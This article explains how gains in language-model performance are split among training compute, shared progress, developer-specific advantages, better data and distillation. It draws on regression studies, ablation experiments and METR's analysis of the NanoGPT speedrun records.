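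Here $y$ is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and $c$ is its training compute. The term $\delta$ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that developers share. The term $\nu$ is the same for all of one developer's models and represents the developer's "secret sauce", meaning methods or data that let it do better than others with the same compute. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is specific to each model.

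Suppose a small developer's model from early 2023 scores 30%, and a DeepSeek model from early 2025, trained with ten times the compute, scores 76%. The left side of the equation, the log-odds, rises by 2.00. Using the study's estimates, we can divide that rise as follows.

| Source of the gain | Rise in log-odds | Share | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 0.79 | 39% | 10-fold |
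| Shared progress | 0.69 | 35% | 7.5-fold |
| DeepSeek's advantage over small developers | 0.28 | 14% | 2.3-fold |
| Specific to the model | 0.24 | 12% | 2-fold |

The last column is 10 raised to the power of (rise / 0.789), where 0.789 is the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than in this example. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone accounts for a rise of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The model-specific part subtracted 1.3, so GPT-4.5 was evidently inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

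Differences between developers appear mainly in smaller models. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, this factor was 186. The researchers suggest this may be because some developers targeted mathematics.

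The study provides good evidence that developers differ, but little evidence about whether the leading ones have a secret advantage. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the standard error implies a rough 95% interval from 0.2-fold to more than 500-fold. Anthropic's estimate is about as uncertain.

The division at the frontier also depends on which models one uses to estimate the effect of compute. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that figure, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 instead of more than 100%. Shared progress becomes equivalent to a 51-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold increase. Compute is still the largest part, but the estimate of "80% to 90%" is less precise than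 it sounds.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because developers don't disclose how much computation those models use to answer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came entirely from training after pretraining, mainly more reinforcement learning. If so, a formula based on pretraining compute would miss the cause of most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Compute would still matter, since reinforcement learning also uses a lot of it.

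### Old ideas that pay off later

Researchers usually measure the contribution of better methods as the part of a gain that extra compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity similarly, as the growth in output that extra labour and machinery don't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models (2024)* gave an early estimate, which implied that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times more efficient each year.

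In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of algorithmic progress experimentally. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer itself, gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but together the changes produced only a 7.9-fold reduction.

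Most of the missing progress seems to come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. The Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, and its advantage grew as the researchers increased compute. The switch to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes the researchers counted contribute a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

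*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* gives an extreme formula for this kind of progress. Let $T$ be training compute, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $C$ capability:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Suppose $A$ stays at 100 and a developer buys more compute, which raises $T$ from 10 to 20 and lets the developer make fuller use of the algorithms it already has. Capability rises from 100 to 400. An analyst who measures algorithmic quality as $C/T$ gets 10 and then 20, and wrongly concludes that the algorithms became twice as good.

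The choice of baseline affects both when progress appears to happen and who gets credit for it. If compute grows about fourfold a year, as it did for notable models, the efficiency of one modern design relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the same design is twice as efficient at every level of compute, so its advantage doesn't grow. A seemingly steady flow of inventions may therefore be the result of one invention, the Transformer in 2017, and repeated increases in compute. The Transformer was public, but the developers with the most compute gained the most from it.

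However, the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the researchers extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. AI researchers may also have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected large budgets. With less compute, they might have found other methods.

Better data is another possible cause of the unexplained progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These small experiments may overstate the importance of data relative to recipes at the frontier, because filtering text well may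 matter less for large models, which can tolerate more poor text, and because many design improvements are meant to make large training runs possible.

The two factors also overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total gain. Their product is 44, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 saved only about a factor of 15. Gundlach and colleagues found similar overlap between components. When gains overlap, each cause's share depends on the order in which one adds them, so no single division is correct.

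### How fast the required compute falls

Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls differ widely. The 2024 estimate of threefold a year covered only pretraining. Ho and colleagues used the data behind their capability index to get a central figure of sixfold a year, with a range from no change to 50-fold. Epoch AI reviewed these and other studies, and its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

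Part of the disagreement comes from a handful of models. Ho and colleagues described capability as

$$C_m = k\ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is a model's training compute, $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To estimate $k$, they needed families of models that differ only in scale, and they had three, all versions of Meta's Llama. With the value from Llama 2, the required compute falls fourfold a year. With the value from Llama 3.1 it falls 20-fold, because extra compute did less for those models and better methods therefore get more of the credit. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

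A more direct method is to find the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability, and track how that amount falls over time. This can greatly overstate progress if the first model at a level was inefficient. xAI's Grok 4 came out about a month before GPT-5, which performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. But the difference came from how much compute each developer used to reach similar performance, not from a fivefold improvement discovered in that month.

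Such a comparison is still useful for estimating how soon somebody will match an expensive model cheaply, but it is a poor estimate of how fast the best methods are improving. Taking the median over many capability levels reduces the effect of extreme cases, though it doesn't separate changes over time from differences between companies.

Statistical models can contain the same mistake. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But a developer with better methods may choose to use more data because it can get more out of the extra data, or less because it can compete with less. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5)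 and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). He also compared the study's estimate of the value of data with experimental estimates, and suggested that the study's rate of progress might be about nine times too high, though he called this a first-pass argument.

Agreement between estimates also doesn't confirm them if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources that all imply costs halve every six to eight months, but two are about the cost of training a model and the third is about the cost of running one.

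### Dividing credit between developers

A developer's improvement may depend on work done elsewhere. It can use published methods, hire a rival's researchers, or buy data from the same suppliers as its competitors. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. If a supplier sells similar programming exercises to several developers, their models may all get better at programming at about the same time.

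Distillation makes credit particularly hard to divide, because analysts usually count only the compute used to train the model that learns from another's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and needed 3% as much compute to train. It looks about 33 times as efficient, although it couldn't have existed without BERT. The same accounting may explain some of Microsoft's large advantage in the study by Mertens and colleagues, because Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from synthetic text written by other models. If another company trained those models, part of Microsoft's measured advantage came from that company's compute.

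Distillation is a better explanation for a follower's rapid progress than for a new record, because a student model usually learns from a teacher that is already at least as good. But distillation could also produce a public record if the teacher is unreleased. A developer could train a very large model, keep it private and release a smaller one that learned from it. The release would look like a sudden gain in efficiency, although most of the compute went into the private model.

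Simultaneous gains by several developers are hard to interpret because they can share a cause. If we counted each record by a reasoning model as separate evidence that AI research had sped up, we would count one change in method several times. New chips can also produce simultaneous gains if several developers receive them in the same quarter.

A regression with a shared time trend can still count one developer's lead as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues divided their data into three periods of nine to twelve months. If they had included reasoning models, OpenAI's first one and DeepSeek's R1 would both have fallen in the last period, and much of the gain would have been attributed to the shared trend even though OpenAI got there first. The developer term wouldn't capture this lead well either, because it assumes that a company's advantage stays constant.

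Differences in timing can help identify the cause of a gain. If a new chip or published method caused the gains, developers who started using it later should have improved later, and those who never used it should not have improved for that reason. But this test requires knowing when each developer began using the chip or method, which companies rarely disclose.

Undisclosed compute is a more basic obstacle. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute as an analyst thinks, the regression will overestimate the efficiency of its methods tenfold. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. Compute remained the main cause when they repeated the analysis without those models, but that can't show how much of GPT-4.5's or Claude's performance came from compute. Even less is known about the compute used for reasoning models. Epoch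 AI found too little public data on the compute used after pretraining to estimate a trend.

### Tracing credit in the NanoGPT speedrun

Credit is much easier to trace in the NanoGPT speedrun, because each record comes with its code and a description of what changed. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 on the main track, where the aim is to train a 124-million-parameter model as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. The 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

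METR, with help from Claude Code, sorted the records by where the idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold | 14% |

Most of the progress therefore came from elsewhere. One contestant, for example, set a record with a 30% gain, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. The contestant holds the record, but the library's developers did most of the difficult work. Inventions became more common once the contestants had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

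Simple changes also contributed more than brilliant ones, with ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate producing about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Progress made this way can be fairly smooth without any single contributor being responsible for it. This result may not carry over to frontier models, where a small trick can stop working and other problems can appear.

Even here, measured progress depends on what is counted. METR cites two analyses of progress since the original training of GPT-2 in 2019. One estimates a 707-fold total speedup on the same hardware, and the other estimates a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost. Both find that the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Some improvements let the hardware work faster without reducing the number of calculations.

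The record also omits failed attempts. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% speedup, and that most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. The total speedup by then was 33-fold, or about 350 successive 1% improvements. At 16 hours each, that is around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR considers the 16-hour estimate very uncertain.

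AI agents share credit with human contributors for four of the 77 records. One agent, Station, discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, but they were similar to recent human ones. Nobody disclosed how much people had guided the agents or how many attempts had failed.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes giving Codex and Claude Code two weeks on the track that counts training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of processor time, Claude Opus 4.7 had reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. That is a real improvement of 2%, but the agents started from years of public research, and people have since reduced the record to 2,600.

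The most important invention in the speedrun was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which appeared in the third record. Moonshot later used it in Kimi K2, and Z.ai in GLM-4.5, so part of both Chinese developers' gains came from a contest that neither of them ran. Someone looking only at benchmark scores might have credited each developer with its own advance.
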